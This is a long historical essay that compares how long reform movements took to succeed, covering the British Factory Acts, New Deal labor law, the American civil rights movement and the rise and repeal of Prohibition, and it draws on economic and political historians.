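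The Factory Act of 1844 extended the 12-hour limit to women, required guards on machinery and made protected workers take their meals at the same time, which made cheating easier to detect. Hutchins and Harrison trace its most important sections to the inspectors' advice. The Commons voted for a ten-hour limit by a majority of nine, but within days it rejected both ten and 12 hours, because five members voted against both. The government then made clear it would resign if it lost, and the ten-hour limit failed by 295 votes to 198.

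The ten-hour limit passed three years later by a majority of 78. *The Times* doubted that many members had changed their minds. But Peel's son was no longer prime minister, and the new cabinet was divided on the question. Trade was also so poor that owners could not keep their mills running even ten hours a day, which made it hard to argue that the country needed two more hours.

The act limited only the hours of women and people under 18, although the workers had always hoped that men's hours would shorten too. Some owners kept their mills open for up to 15 hours by calling protected workers in and out in shifts, and in 1850 a court ruled this legal. Parliament stopped the practice for women and young people that year, but in exchange it raised their working week from 58 hours to 60.

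### What workers bore in the meantime

Wages give a rough measure of what the wait cost. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Between 1800 and 1830 they did not rise at all. If wages had kept pace with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840:

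shortfall = 1.46 ÷ 1.12 − 1 ≈ 30%

Allen finds that profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. Wages caught up between 1840 and 1900, growing by 123% while output per worker grew by 90%.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) argues that the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages was smaller. By Allen's own method, output per worker rose by 39% rather than 46%, and the cost-of-living index that Allen preferred gives a wage increase of 18%. Those figures reduce the gap to about 18%. Other researchers estimate that real wages rose by 35% or 46.5% over the same years, which would remove most or all of the gap, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data.

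The larger disagreement is over who gained. Allen estimates that labor's share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, to 60%. Crafts compares wages with the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton cloth for export, which was becoming much cheaper. Workers spent their pay on food and rent, so their living standards could lag even if their share of national output held steady. The cost of living matters more for the people waiting for reform, and even Crafts finds that wages adjusted for it lagged between 1820 and 1840.

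Neither estimate shows that factory law ended the lag. Allen attributes the recovery to investment, which eventually caught up with the new technology and raised the demand for labor. Wage figures also leave out the harms the acts were meant to prevent, such as exhaustion, injuries and lost schooling.

### American courts and the missing decades

American workers had struck for a ten-hour day by the 1830s. In 1866 the new National Labor Union called for an eight-hour day, and two years later Congress granted it to laborers employed by the federal government. Private employers were harder to persuade. Hundreds of thousands of workers struck for eight hours in May 1886, but a bomb killed police officers at a rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square, and the authorities arrested labor radicals. That December, craft unions founded the American Federation of Labor (AFL).

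The Wagner Act of 1935, which protected workers' right to form unions, came 49 years after the AFL's founding. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a national minimum wage and required overtime pay, came 52 years after the founding. The AFL did not seek such a law for all 52 years, because for decades its leaders preferred to win shorter hours for men through bargaining.

States passed protective laws during those years, but judges struck many of them down. New York limited bakers to ten hours a day in 1895. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the limit violated the freedom of bakers and their employers to make contracts. The Court did accept limits on women's hours in 1908.

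| Law | Courts block or narrow it | Next comparable protection | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois eight-hour limit for women, 1893 | 1895 | State ten-hour limit, 1909 | 14 |
| New York ten-hour limit for bakers, 1895 | 1905 | Supreme Court accepts Oregon's ten-hour limit for factory workers, 1917 | 12 |
| Federal ban on firing railroad workers for joining a union, 1898 | 1908 | Railway Labor Act, 1926 | 18 |
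| Federal limits on court orders against strikes, 1914 | 1921 | Norris-LaGuardia Act, 1932 | 11 |
| Federal child labor law, 1916 | 1918 | Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | 20 |

The child labor law had been in force for nine months when the Court ruled, again by five to four, that Congress could not use its power over trade between states to regulate factory work. Congress then taxed companies that employed children, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it.

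These gaps are upper limits on the delay that judges caused, since lawmakers might have weakened or repealed some of the laws anyway. The 1916 act also did not cover children on farms, where most working children were. But the rulings probably discouraged other attempts that left no trace in the record. When British judges opened a loophole in the Ten Hours Act, Parliament could respond the same year with an ordinary law, but Americans had to amend the Constitution or wait for the Court to reverse itself.

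Courts also acted directly against unions by ordering strikers back to work. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 stopped federal judges from issuing most such orders. A Republican president signed it a year before Franklin Roosevelt began the New Deal, his program of recovery and reform.

The Wagner Act required employers to bargain with unions their workers had chosen, and it created a federal board to enforce this. Many companies ignored it because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. The Court upheld it in April 1937 by five to four. In 1941 the Court also upheld the Fair Labor Standards Act and overturned its 1918 child labor ruling. Both acts excluded farm and domestic workers, which left out many Black workers in the South. Temin argues in *Changes in Labor Relations during the New Deal and War* that the changes that began with the recovery act of 1933 took a decade and a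 half to settle.

### Who won the Wagner Act

Goldfield (1989) argues in *Worker Insurgency, Radical Organization, and New Deal Labor Legislation* that strikes and radical organizers decisively influenced the Wagner Act. About 1.5 million workers struck in 1934. Communists were prominent in the San Francisco strike, Trotskyists led the Minneapolis strike, and other socialists helped lead the Toledo strike. According to Goldfield, politicians wanted to contain this militancy before it grew.

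The political scientists Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold emphasized the state's role instead. In their account, the Democratic landslide in the 1934 elections produced a Congress willing to pass the bill, and Senator Robert Wagner and officials on the early New Deal labor boards had learned what an enforceable law would require. They debated Goldfield in *Explaining New Deal Labor Policy* (1990).

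The timing gives Skocpol and Finegold some support. Wagner's first bill failed in the spring of 1934, while the strikes were spreading, and Congress passed a weak substitute. A stronger bill passed the Senate easily in May 1935, after the election. Yet the strikes may have helped elect that Congress, and they had shown that the substitute was not working. Congress probably kept returning to labor law because of the strikes, but the election better explains why it passed a strong act in 1935 rather than 1934.

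It is also unclear how independent the strikes were of the law. The recovery act of 1933 recognized a right to organize, and unions used this to recruit. *Labor and the Political Leadership of New Deal America* describes how some historians credited the government with making rapid union growth possible, while others saw the legislation as a reluctant response to militancy. Labor activists still debate the question. The writer Eric Blanc has argued that the state and electoral politics were central to the upsurge, but Moody disputes this in *Worker insurgency and the New Deal*.

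### Polanyi's countermovement

The economic historian Karl Polanyi proposed a more general explanation in *The Great Transformation* (1944). Markets treat labor and land as goods, although nobody produced them for sale, and Polanyi thought a society would destroy itself if it let markets fully control them. He argued that the spread of markets therefore provokes a protective countermovement, drawn from several classes and often without a common plan. As evidence, he pointed out that countries with very different governments and ideologies passed similar factory laws.

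British politics fits this description well, since Tory landowners, radical workers and large manufacturers all helped to pass the Factory Acts, for different reasons. The timing is harder to judge because it depends on the starting date. Polanyi thought that England had no competitive labor market until 1834, when a new poor law ended the practice of topping up low wages from parish funds. By that date, the Ten Hours Act took 13 years, which looks like a prompt reaction to the market, but the first paid inspectors arrived a year too early to be a reaction to it. Counted from Arkwright's patent, the Ten Hours Act took 78 years and the introduction of paid inspectors took 64.

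The American record fits less well. The country's first successful water-powered cotton mill opened in 1790, 148 years before the Fair Labor Standards Act. Massachusetts limited women and minors in factories to ten hours a day in 1874, 84 years after the mill opened. That is close to the British figure, but workers in many other states waited much longer. Polanyi's theory may explain why industrial countries eventually adopted such laws, but it does not predict when they would adopt them.

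Polanyi thought the speed of change mattered as much as its direction. His example was the enclosure of common land under the Tudors and early Stuarts. Royal governments failed to stop it, but in his view they slowed it enough for many country people to find other work.

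## The American civil rights movement to 1965

Most of the Black southerners excluded from New Deal labor law could not vote against the members of Congress responsible. Reformers had already founded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) in 1909 to fight such exclusion. In 1964, 55 years later, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, which banned segregation in public places and discrimination in employment. Many histories of the movement begin with the Montgomery bus boycott, which started about nine years before the act. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 became law five months after police attacked marchers at Selma, Alabama.

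| Clock starts | *Brown v. Board of Education*, 1954 | Civil Rights Act, 1964 | Voting Rights Act, 1965 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founding of the NAACP, 1909 | 45 | 55 | 56 |
| Unions and radicals take up civil rights, about 1938 | 16 | 26 | 27 |
| Southern Democrats revolt against Truman, 1948 | 6 | 16 | 17 |
| Montgomery boycott, 1955 | n/a | 9 | 10 |
| Greensboro sit-in, 1960 | n/a | 4 | 5 |
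| Selma marches, March 1965 | n/a | n/a | 5 months |

For voting rights, even 1909, the year the NAACP was founded, is a late starting point. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited states from denying the vote on account of race. If enactment counts as success, Black men won the vote that year, but enforcement took another 95 years. Southern Democrats first used violence and fraud to keep Black voters away, then changed the law. From 1890 Mississippi let registrars reject anyone whose interpretation of the constitution they considered unreasonable, and other states copied the idea. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 5,320 in 1900, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Political Participation* (1968).

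### Congress, the courts and the White House

The NAACP campaigned unsuccessfully for decades for a federal law against lynching. The House passed anti-lynching bills in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but none got through the Senate, where southern members could block a bill by refusing to end debate. Franklin Roosevelt never endorsed one, even after winning re-election by a huge margin in 1936 (McAdam 1999, *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*). Mississippi alone had at least 33 lynchings between 1930 and 1950, according to a count cited in *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement* (Morris 1999). Congress made lynching a federal hate crime in 2022, a hundred years after the first House vote.

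Civil rights advocates could win change through the courts without the Senate's consent. In the mid-1930s NAACP leaders judged that legal opinion was moving their way and planned a campaign against segregated schools. In 1938 the Supreme Court ruled that Missouri had to admit a Black applicant, Lloyd Gaines, to its law school or set up another one for him in the state. In 1954, about 20 years after the campaign began, it ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. As part of a wider trend, the share of race cases in which the Court ruled in favor of Black civil rights rose from 43% between 1876 and 1930 to 91% between 1931 and 1955, according to lecture notes by the sociologist Oliver (2014) that summarize McAdam's research.

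A favorable court ruling could change very little. Texas Democrats barred Black voters from their primary, which effectively decided elections in a one-party state. In 1927 the Supreme Court struck down the state law that required this. Texas then let the party's executive committee decide who could vote, and the Court ruled against that in 1932. In 1935 the Court allowed the party's convention to impose the same ban, and it did not reverse itself until 1944. South Carolina responded by repealing all its laws on primaries, hoping the ruling would no longer apply. When federal judges rejected this, the state's Democrats required primary voters to swear that they believed in segregation, until a judge blocked the oath in 1948.

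*Brown* met similar resistance. The Court left local authorities to carry it out, and ten years later very few Black children in the South attended school with white children.

The movement's fastest victory in these decades came by presidential order. In 1941 the union leader A. Philip Randolph organized thousands of Black Americans to march on Washington against discrimination in the defense industries. On June 25, before anyone had marched, President Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order banning that discrimination. Randolph needed only months because Roosevelt could act without Congress and a mass march would have embarrassed him. In 1948 Harry Truman also used an executive order to begin desegregating the armed forces. But Roosevelt's order covered only defense work. A general ban on job discrimination had to pass the Senate and did not become law until 1964, 23 years after Roosevelt's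 order.

### From Montgomery to Selma

In December 1955 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began a boycott of the city's segregated buses. It lasted more than a year, until a Supreme Court ruling ended bus segregation in the state. *Aldon Morris on the Civil Rights movement* (2023) reports that an earlier boycott in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, had influenced Montgomery's leaders. The Montgomery boycott made a young minister, Martin Luther King Jr., famous and showed that a whole community could keep up a protest. It also alarmed many white southerners. Membership of the White Citizens' Councils, which defended segregation, grew from 60,000 in November 1955 to 250,000 a few months later, according to Oliver's notes.

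Congress passed civil rights acts in 1957 and 1960, but neither gave the movement a substantial part of what it wanted. The acts let the Attorney General sue on behalf of people whom registrars had turned away. The suits were slow and reached few counties. The Justice Department brought 26 suits in five states in about five years. The Commission on Civil Rights found that Black registration rose significantly only in limited areas, and that the voting provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 were no more effective.

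On February 1, 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked for service. Within two months, students had held sit-ins in at least 70 cities.

In 1961 and 1962, demonstrators in Albany, Georgia, challenged every form of segregation in the city at once. The police made mass arrests but avoided violence, the civil rights organizations quarreled with each other, and the city conceded nothing. King and his colleagues planned their 1963 campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, more carefully. They boycotted downtown stores, which gave businesspeople a reason to break with the politicians. The authorities attacked demonstrators in front of television cameras. In the next ten weeks, by the count Morris cites, southerners held 758 demonstrations in 186 cities and police made at least 14,733 arrests. The Civil Rights Act became law on July 2, 1964,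 after the Senate voted for the first time to end a filibuster against a civil rights bill.

King then went to Selma to press for a separate law on voting. In early March 1965, Alabama police beat and tear-gassed marchers who had set out for the state capital. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Voting Rights Act of 1965*, the attacks prompted the Johnson administration to intervene and soon afterwards to propose a bill. It became law on August 6, five months after the attacks. Congress could act quickly in a crisis, but organizers had been trying to register voters in Selma since 1963, and people there had been trying to vote for much longer. Researchers have used statistical tests to estimate how much the protests changed votes in Congress.

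### Why the buildup took so long

McAdam's *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930-1970* (1982) explains the movement's timing by three conditions, all of which improved after about 1930. A movement needs political opportunity, which arises when changes in society weaken the arrangements that keep it out of power. It also needs organizations through which people can act. Finally, its members must come to believe that their situation is unjust and that they can change it together, which McAdam called "cognitive liberation".

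| Condition | Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political opportunity | Black migrants to the North, per decade | 200,000 (1900–09) | 500,000 (1910–19) |
| Political opportunity | Black farm operators | 915,000 (1920) | 267,000 (1959) |
| Organizational strength | Share of Black southerners living in urban areas | 34% (1930) | 58% (1960) |
| Organizational strength | Students at Black colleges | 2,641 (1915–16) | 12,922 (1928) |

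Cotton connects most of these figures. While planters needed cheap labor, they had an incentive to keep Black workers in debt and without votes, and northern business interests accepted this. Then the boll weevil, falling prices and machinery reduced the need for workers, and after 1920 planters stopped trying to keep them from leaving. *Understanding the Civil Rights Movement* (2022) treats McAdam's three conditions as secondary to such economic forces.

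Black migrants who went north could vote. Of those who moved between 1910 and 1960, 87% settled in seven large industrial states that often decided presidential elections. Over the same period, the Black population grew by 92% and the number of Black voters in presidential elections by 800%. McAdam calculates that the Democrats would have lost in 1944 and 1948 if the two parties' shares of the Black vote had been reversed.

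Other migrants moved to southern cities. Rural churches had been small and poor, often sharing a minister, whereas city congregations could pay an educated minister whom no white employer could fire. Black colleges grew most after 1940, partly because southern states responded to the *Gaines* ruling by giving them money to avoid admitting Black students to white universities. Students from these colleges later led the sit-ins. Churches, colleges and the NAACP started half of all the movement's protest events between 1955 and 1960, and another 24% followed from those events.

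McAdam's evidence on belief comes mostly from surveys. In 1947, 75% of Black respondents expected a son to have better chances than they had, compared with 62% of white respondents. In 1963, 51% of Black respondents said they would join a march and 47% said they would go to jail. But hope may have resulted from victories as well as caused them, because NAACP membership rose after favorable court decisions.

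These measures make it easy to see why a mass movement would have faced far worse odds in 1910, but they don't explain as well why Congress acted in 1964 rather than 1950. The conditions improved together over decades, so a single case cannot show which mattered most or how much of each was enough.

McAdam later concluded that the original account had neglected foreign affairs. Truman was politically weak, yet he took up civil rights at the risk of losing the white South, whereas Roosevelt had avoided the issue while secure in office. McAdam attributes the change to the Cold War, which had made American racism an embarrassment abroad. In December 1952, in a brief supporting the plaintiffs in *Brown*, the government told the Supreme Court that discrimination supplied material for Communist propaganda. The brief is good evidence that officials cared about the damage abroad. But McAdam's own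 election figures suggest that Truman also had a domestic motive, because he could not have won in 1948 without strong Black support.

Morris pays more attention to what local people built. He uses the term "local movement center" for the organization within a subordinate community that mobilizes its people and coordinates their protest. One example was the Montgomery Improvement Association, which ran the bus boycott. Such centers brought together churches and clubs that had previously competed, and Oliver notes that their leaders, including King, were often relative newcomers. Morris argues that the 1960 sit-ins spread so fast because these centers already existed. Activists had held at least 16 earlier sit-ins, and after Greensboro the organizer Ella Baker telephoned people she knew at colleges to ask what they were going to do.

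Statistical work gives this explanation only partial support. *From Protest to Organization* analyzed where and when the 1960 sit-ins occurred and found that organization had only modest positive effects. *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why* warns that most case studies chose cities where protests took place. Such studies would omit a city with strong churches and an active NAACP branch but no sit-in. Students who joined the protests had strong grievances and believed that most white people did not insist on strict segregation. This belief fits McAdam's third condition.

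The movement's own organizations also caused some delay. In the late 1950s, Ella Baker proposed that King's organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, run citizenship schools to prepare people to register to vote. The ministers who led it did not adopt the idea until 1961, after their first voter registration drive failed.

### When the movement began

The historian Jacquelyn Dowd Hall argues in *The Long Civil Rights Movement and the Political Uses of the Past* (2005) that the familiar story, from *Brown* to the Voting Rights Act, starts too late. Hall says the movement took root in the late 1930s among trade unionists, Black radicals and New Deal liberals, and that half a million unionized Black workers were at the forefront in the 1940s. They wanted the vote and an end to discrimination, but also union wages, full employment and health care for everyone. Hall calls this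 period the movement's "decisive first phase". Hall also argues that if the movement is remembered as wanting only equal treatment under the law, conservatives today can say that it got what it wanted in the 1960s and that later measures such as affirmative action betrayed it.

In *The "Long Movement" as Vampire* (2007), the historians Sundiata Cha-Jua and Clarence Lang replied that a movement stretched over so many decades is, like a vampire, undying and outside history. They argue that anti-communism broke the earlier movement in the late 1940s. The government pursued radicals such as W. E. B. Du Bois and Paul Robeson, some organizations collapsed, and liberals abandoned positions they had held since the 1930s. In their view, the movement of 1955 to 1965 had different goals and ideas and was a distinct wave of a much longer Black struggle. They also note that only three of the 24 articles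 in two leading collections of long-movement research cover the years between 1947 and the Montgomery boycott.

Scholars disagree about when the movement began, so they also differ on how long it took to succeed. *Black Freedom Movement* dates the start to the Montgomery bus boycott, because the protests there created their own institutions instead of simply continuing the NAACP's work. McAdam once focused on the years after Montgomery but now treats the boycott as an escalation. On this view, the conflict had begun by 1948 at the latest, when southern Democrats left their party over Truman's civil rights program and ran their own presidential candidate.

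Cha-Jua and Lang argue persuasively that the goals and ideas changed. But a break in activity is a poor reason to restart the count if the same people still lack the same rights, and British abolition is counted from 1787 despite a 16-year lull. The count from 1955 measures how long mass protest took to win. The 55 years from the NAACP's founding compare better with the 51 years from the first national women's suffrage associations, because both counts start with the founding of a national organization.

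Hall's starting date also affects the end date, because the acts of 1964 and 1965 contained only part of the program that unionists sought in the 1940s. Congress has still not enacted another part, universal health care.

The two sides also disagree about how the Cold War affected the timing of reform. Cha-Jua and Lang think that repression very probably delayed a mass movement by at least a decade, while McAdam thinks that rivalry with the Soviet Union pushed the federal government to act. Both could be right, since a government worried about its image abroad might grant reforms while silencing the radicals who demanded them. Nobody can say whether, on balance, the Cold War hastened or delayed the 1964 act.

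### Registration after 1965

The Voting Rights Act took effect quickly because it did not depend on lawsuits. It suspended literacy tests in six southern states and in 40 counties of North Carolina, and let the Attorney General send federal examiners to counties where registrars discriminated. States under the act's special rules also needed federal approval to change their voting laws, which made it harder to replace one barrier with another, as South Carolina had done after 1944.

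The table gives the share of Black adults registered to vote. The 1988 figures come from the Justice Department's *Introduction To Federal Voting Rights Laws*.

| State | Before the act | Commission's 1968 report | November 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% | 74.2% |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% | 68.4% |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% | 77.1% |
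| South Carolina | 37.3% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Local registrars added more voters than federal examiners did. Registrars had added some 416,000 Black voters by May 1967, while examiners had approved about 151,000 nonwhite voters in 58 counties by the end of that year. Many registrars probably complied because they did not want examiners sent to their own counties.

The Commission reported in 1968 that some officials who could no longer keep Black people off the rolls had instead diluted their votes or kept Black candidates from running. It also reported that intimidation and economic dependence still deterred many people from voting. In Mississippi, the gap between white and Black registration rates was 63 percentage points in March 1965 and still six points in 1988.

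## Temperance, Prohibition and repeal

Opponents of alcohol won a constitutional amendment in January 1919, when the states ratified the Eighteenth. It banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating drink. The states repealed it in December 1933 by ratifying the Twenty-first Amendment. The Eighteenth is the only amendment the United States has ever repealed.

| Reform | Clock starts | Time to ratification |
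| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | American Temperance Society, 1826 | 93 years |
| Prohibition | Maine law, 1851 | 68 years |
| Prohibition | Prohibition Party, 1869 | 50 years |
| Prohibition | Woman's Christian Temperance Union, 1874 | 45 years |
| Prohibition | Anti-Saloon League, 1893–95 | About 25 years |
| Prohibition | Congress proposes the amendment, December 1917 | 13 months |
| Repeal | Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, 1918 | 15 years |
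| Repeal | Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, 1929 | 4½ years |
| Repeal | Congress proposes the amendment, February 1933 | 288 days |

The leading organizations took about 25 years to win Prohibition and 15 to win repeal. The 93-year figure for Prohibition covers the whole movement, while the 15-year figure for repeal covers a single organization, so the sixfold difference between them overstates how much faster repeal was.

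### From pledges to the Constitution

The American Temperance Society asked people to sign a pledge to give up liquor and did not at first seek laws against it. The economic historian Jason Taylor, interviewed in the Mackinac Center's *The Great Depression Pushed Relegalization Into the Overton Window*, says that temperance organizations had recruited 12% of the population before their leaders turned to local bans in the 1830s. Maine banned the sale of liquor statewide in 1851, and about a dozen states and territories soon copied it. Most of these laws were repealed or struck down in court, though Maine restored its own in 1858, two years after repealing it.

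The Prohibition Party was the first national body founded to demand a legal ban on alcohol, so the 50 years from its founding to national Prohibition are the closest match to the 51 years suffragists waited after founding their first national associations. The party ran its own candidates, very few of whom won. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union organized women, most of whom could not yet vote. In the 1880s, prohibitionists campaigned to put bans into state constitutions, with limited success.

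The Anti-Saloon League began in Ohio in 1893 and became a national organization in 1895. *Pathways to Prohibition* (Szymanski 2003) compares the campaigns of the 1880s with those of the League's era and argues that moderation can be the most effective way to win radical change. The League's moderate demand was local option, a law that let the voters of a town or county decide whether to allow liquor sales. Legislators could vote for local option without supporting a ban. The League then campaigned in places where its supporters, known as drys, already had a majority. Each victory gave it experienced local workers and a legislator who had to answer to a dry district, which helped it win bans over larger areas.

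The League also avoided the Prohibition Party's main mistake of asking voters to leave the two major parties. It backed any Republican or Democrat who would vote dry, regardless of the candidate's private views or drinking habits. Suppose that six of every 100 voters care about liquor above all else, and that the other 94 split 49 to 45 between two candidates. The six would elect nobody by voting for a third party, but if they all voted for the trailing candidate, that candidate would win 51 to 49.

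This method also suited politicians. Ley and Clayton (2018) argue in *Constitutional Choices* that both parties had drys and their opponents, the wets, among their voters, and that the need to manage these divisions led to an amendment that neither national party had endorsed.

The League succeeded partly because it was moderate, but it also had better luck than the campaigners of the 1880s. Marilley, reviewing Szymanski's book in 2004, concludes that a movement needs both flexible local strategies and favorable conditions for turning local gains into a national reform.

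A national ban was not the obvious goal at first. In *Constitutional Blemishes*, Schrad (2007) counted magazine articles on alcohol policy and found that prohibition did not clearly dominate the discussion until about 1906. Its main rival was the Swedish Gothenburg system, under which a local trust ran the liquor shops and gave the profits to public causes, so nobody gained by selling more.

### What the income tax and the war changed

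For several decades before the First World War, liquor taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue, according to Boudreaux and Pritchard's *The Price of Prohibition*. Congress could hardly ban liquor without replacing that money. The modern income tax began in 1913 and raised $125 million in 1916. In October 1917 Congress raised the rates to pay for the war, expecting the new law to bring in $2.5 billion a year. Two months later, Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment. Boudreaux and Pritchard conclude that the income tax made Prohibition affordable.

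The income tax probably did more to enlarge the majority for prohibition than to create it. In December 1914 the House voted for a prohibition amendment by 197 to 190, well short of the two-thirds it needed. The income tax had raised only $71 million that year, compared with more than $500 million from liquor taxes and customs duties. Most members who voted were ready to give up the liquor tax before they had seen that the income tax could replace it.

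The war helped the drys. Grain was scarce, so Congress banned the production of spirits in 1917, and abstaining became a patriotic sacrifice. Many large brewers had German names. *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979) describes how investigators found that the German-American Alliance, which brewers financed, had engaged in pro-German activities. The industry was also divided, because some brewers thought a ban would cover only spirits and leave them with more customers.

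Congress held no committee hearings on the amendment, and the House debated it for less than six hours. The drys expected ratification to take three or four years, but it took 13 months. In January 1919 alone, after the fighting had ended, 29 states ratified. The drys had already been winning bans state by state. According to Schrad, the number of states with their own bans rose from 10 to 32 between 1915 and 1918, close to the 36 needed for ratification. The war probably brought the amendment forward by some years, but it could not have done so without the League's earlier work in the states.

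### The campaign for repeal

William Stayton, a lawyer and former naval officer, persuaded friends to found the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment on November 12, 1918, the day after the armistice. Stayton had no financial interest in liquor and objected mainly to federal control of what he considered a local matter. The association formed too late to affect the amendment's ratification. By 1926 it claimed 750,000 members, according to Gale's *Papers of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment*, but repeal still looked impossible.

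The campaign changed after December 12, 1927, when 18 men, many prominent in business or politics, met at the Washington home of James Wadsworth, a former senator. One was Pierre du Pont, the retired chairman of General Motors and of his family's chemical company. In *Pierre S. du Pont and the Making of an Anti-Prohibition Activist*, Dighe credits him with turning the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment into a well-financed propaganda machine.

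Politicians still assumed that women, who had done much to win Prohibition, would defend it almost unanimously. Pauline Sabin, a leading Republican fund-raiser, had supported the ban because she thought it would help her two sons. She came to believe it was teaching children to despise the law, and in May 1929 she founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform. By December 1931 the group claimed 400,000 members, more than the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, and by the 1932 election it claimed 1.1 million. Kyvig thinks these figures are somewhat exaggerated.

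In 1932 the Democrats promised repeal, while the Republicans offered a compromise that satisfied neither side. The Democrats won the presidency and large majorities in Congress. On December 5 the outgoing House fell six votes short of the two-thirds needed to propose repeal. The Senate passed a revised repeal amendment on February 16, 1933, and the House passed it four days later.

Congress sent the repeal amendment to state conventions instead of legislatures, the only time it has done so. Nobody knew who was supposed to organize the conventions. A small group, the Voluntary Committee of Lawyers, had already drafted a model bill, and the group's allies took it to every legislature then in session. Within four months, 39 states had arranged conventions. In nearly all of them, voters chose between delegates pledged for and against repeal, so the election worked as a referendum. Of nearly 21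 million voters in 37 states, 72.9% chose repeal. The conventions were a formality, and New Hampshire's took 17 minutes. Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify on December 5.

### Why repeal was faster

Repeal started with far more support than the temperance movement had in 1826. In 1924 only 50.5% of Massachusetts voters approved a state prohibition law, so its opponents needed to persuade very few people to gain a majority. They also did not have to convince anyone that an untried policy would work, since most adults could remember legal drinking.

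Prohibition's failure was also easy to see in speakeasies, gang murders and bribed officials. Opinion was turning well before the stock market crash of October 1929. In November 1928, 62.6% of Massachusetts voters asked for repeal of the amendment, and in April 1929, 63.3% of Wisconsin voters chose to repeal their state's enforcement law. In polls by the magazine *Literary Digest*, support for repeal rose from 20.6% in 1922 to 40.4% in 1930. The magazine did not poll a random sample, but the state votes also suggest that opinion was turning.

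The ban's failure alone did not persuade Congress to repeal it. In February 1929 Congress increased the penalties for breaking the liquor laws, and fewer than a quarter of the House voted against the bill. In 1931 a federal commission recommended more money for enforcement. According to Schrad, some of its members thought the ban was unenforceable but agreed to give it another try because they doubted that repeal was achievable.

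Boudreaux and Pritchard think that the loss of tax revenue was decisive in bringing about repeal. They point out that legislatures often leave failed laws in place, and that several states still had unenforced laws against adultery in the 1990s. But between 1930 and 1933 federal income tax receipts fell by 60% after adjusting for prices, and taxes on legal liquor could replace some of the money. A House leader of the repeal effort said in 1934 that without this argument, repeal would have taken at least ten more years.

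This explanation only partly fits the votes in the House. In March 1932, when tax receipts had already been falling for more than a year, a repeal measure won just 187 votes. Nine months later, 272 members of the same House voted for repeal. The main change was the election, which politicians took as a mandate to end Prohibition. The Depression was the main reason for the Democratic landslide, but the politicians were right about voters' views on Prohibition, as nine states voted on election day to abolish their own prohibition laws.

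Other countries gave up prohibition without a depression. By Schrad's count, ten countries adopted national bans between 1914 and 1921, and eight had dropped them by 1927. American repeal, unlike theirs, required an amendment to the US Constitution, which needs the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The Depression may have been necessary in the United States mainly because an amendment was so hard to pass.

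Ley and Clayton offer another explanation, that members of Congress lost interest in Prohibition once civil service rules stopped them from giving enforcement jobs to their supporters. Those rules came in 1927, yet Congress voted for harsher penalties in 1929. Losing control of these jobs may have made the ban easier to abandon, but it does not explain the sudden change in 1932.

Wealthy backers helped the repeal campaign. The association spent more than $300,000 on congressional races in the five months before the 1932 election, almost a quarter of what the Democratic National Committee spent. Prohibition's supporters said the rich wanted a liquor tax to replace their own taxes, and Pierre du Pont's brother Irénée had said such a tax could save General Motors $10 million. But money is a weak explanation for a vote of almost three to one. The lawyers' committee, whose budget never exceeded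 about $15,000 a year, may have saved more time than the donors did. Jouett Shouse, the association's president, estimated that acting before the legislatures adjourned could save as much as two years.

It is less clear whether the conventions saved time. They probably did more to make ratification certain than to make it fast. Wets feared the legislatures because dry rural districts were overrepresented in them. By Shouse's count, 132 state senators in the right 13 states could have blocked repeal. But Senator John Blaine, who drafted the original resolution, expected conventions to take four years or more and thought legislatures would act quickly. The legislatures had to set up the conventions, and 43 of them did, so perhaps they would have ratified repeal themselves. Still, a legislator from a dry district could more safely let the voters decide than vote for repeal.

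Kyvig attributes repeal mainly to an election held during the Depression in which the parties differed clearly on liquor. He thinks repeal was very likely possible only in such circumstances. The votes in the House support this view. Public opposition to Prohibition made repeal possible, and the election turned that opposition into votes in Congress. Without the Depression, the Democrats might not have won in 1932, and repeal could have taken years longer.

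### A new movement or an old interest

Liquor sellers had fought dry laws since the 1850s through trade associations that lobbied legislators and went to court, according to *Wet Businessmen vs. Prohibition*, a paper on the industry's politics. If repeal was their victory, the count should start some 65 years before 1918, which means repeal took about 80 years.

Kyvig argues that the repeal movement was unrelated to the old opposition to Prohibition. After 1919, most brewers and distillers stopped fighting the ban and either closed or turned to products such as soft drinks and ice cream. The new leaders had different motives, and some, like Sabin, had supported the ban. The argument is convincing for the organizations, but many voters wanted legal alcohol, as the liquor industry's customers always had.

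The men's association is also a doubtful fit for the definition of a movement, because its leaders already had power. They included some of the richest men in the country, and one of them, John Raskob, chaired the Democratic National Committee until 1932. The women's organization fits better because it had a mass membership, though wealthy women led it. The 15 years that repeal took are therefore a poor guide to how long outsiders need to win a new policy.

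### What a temporary win is worth

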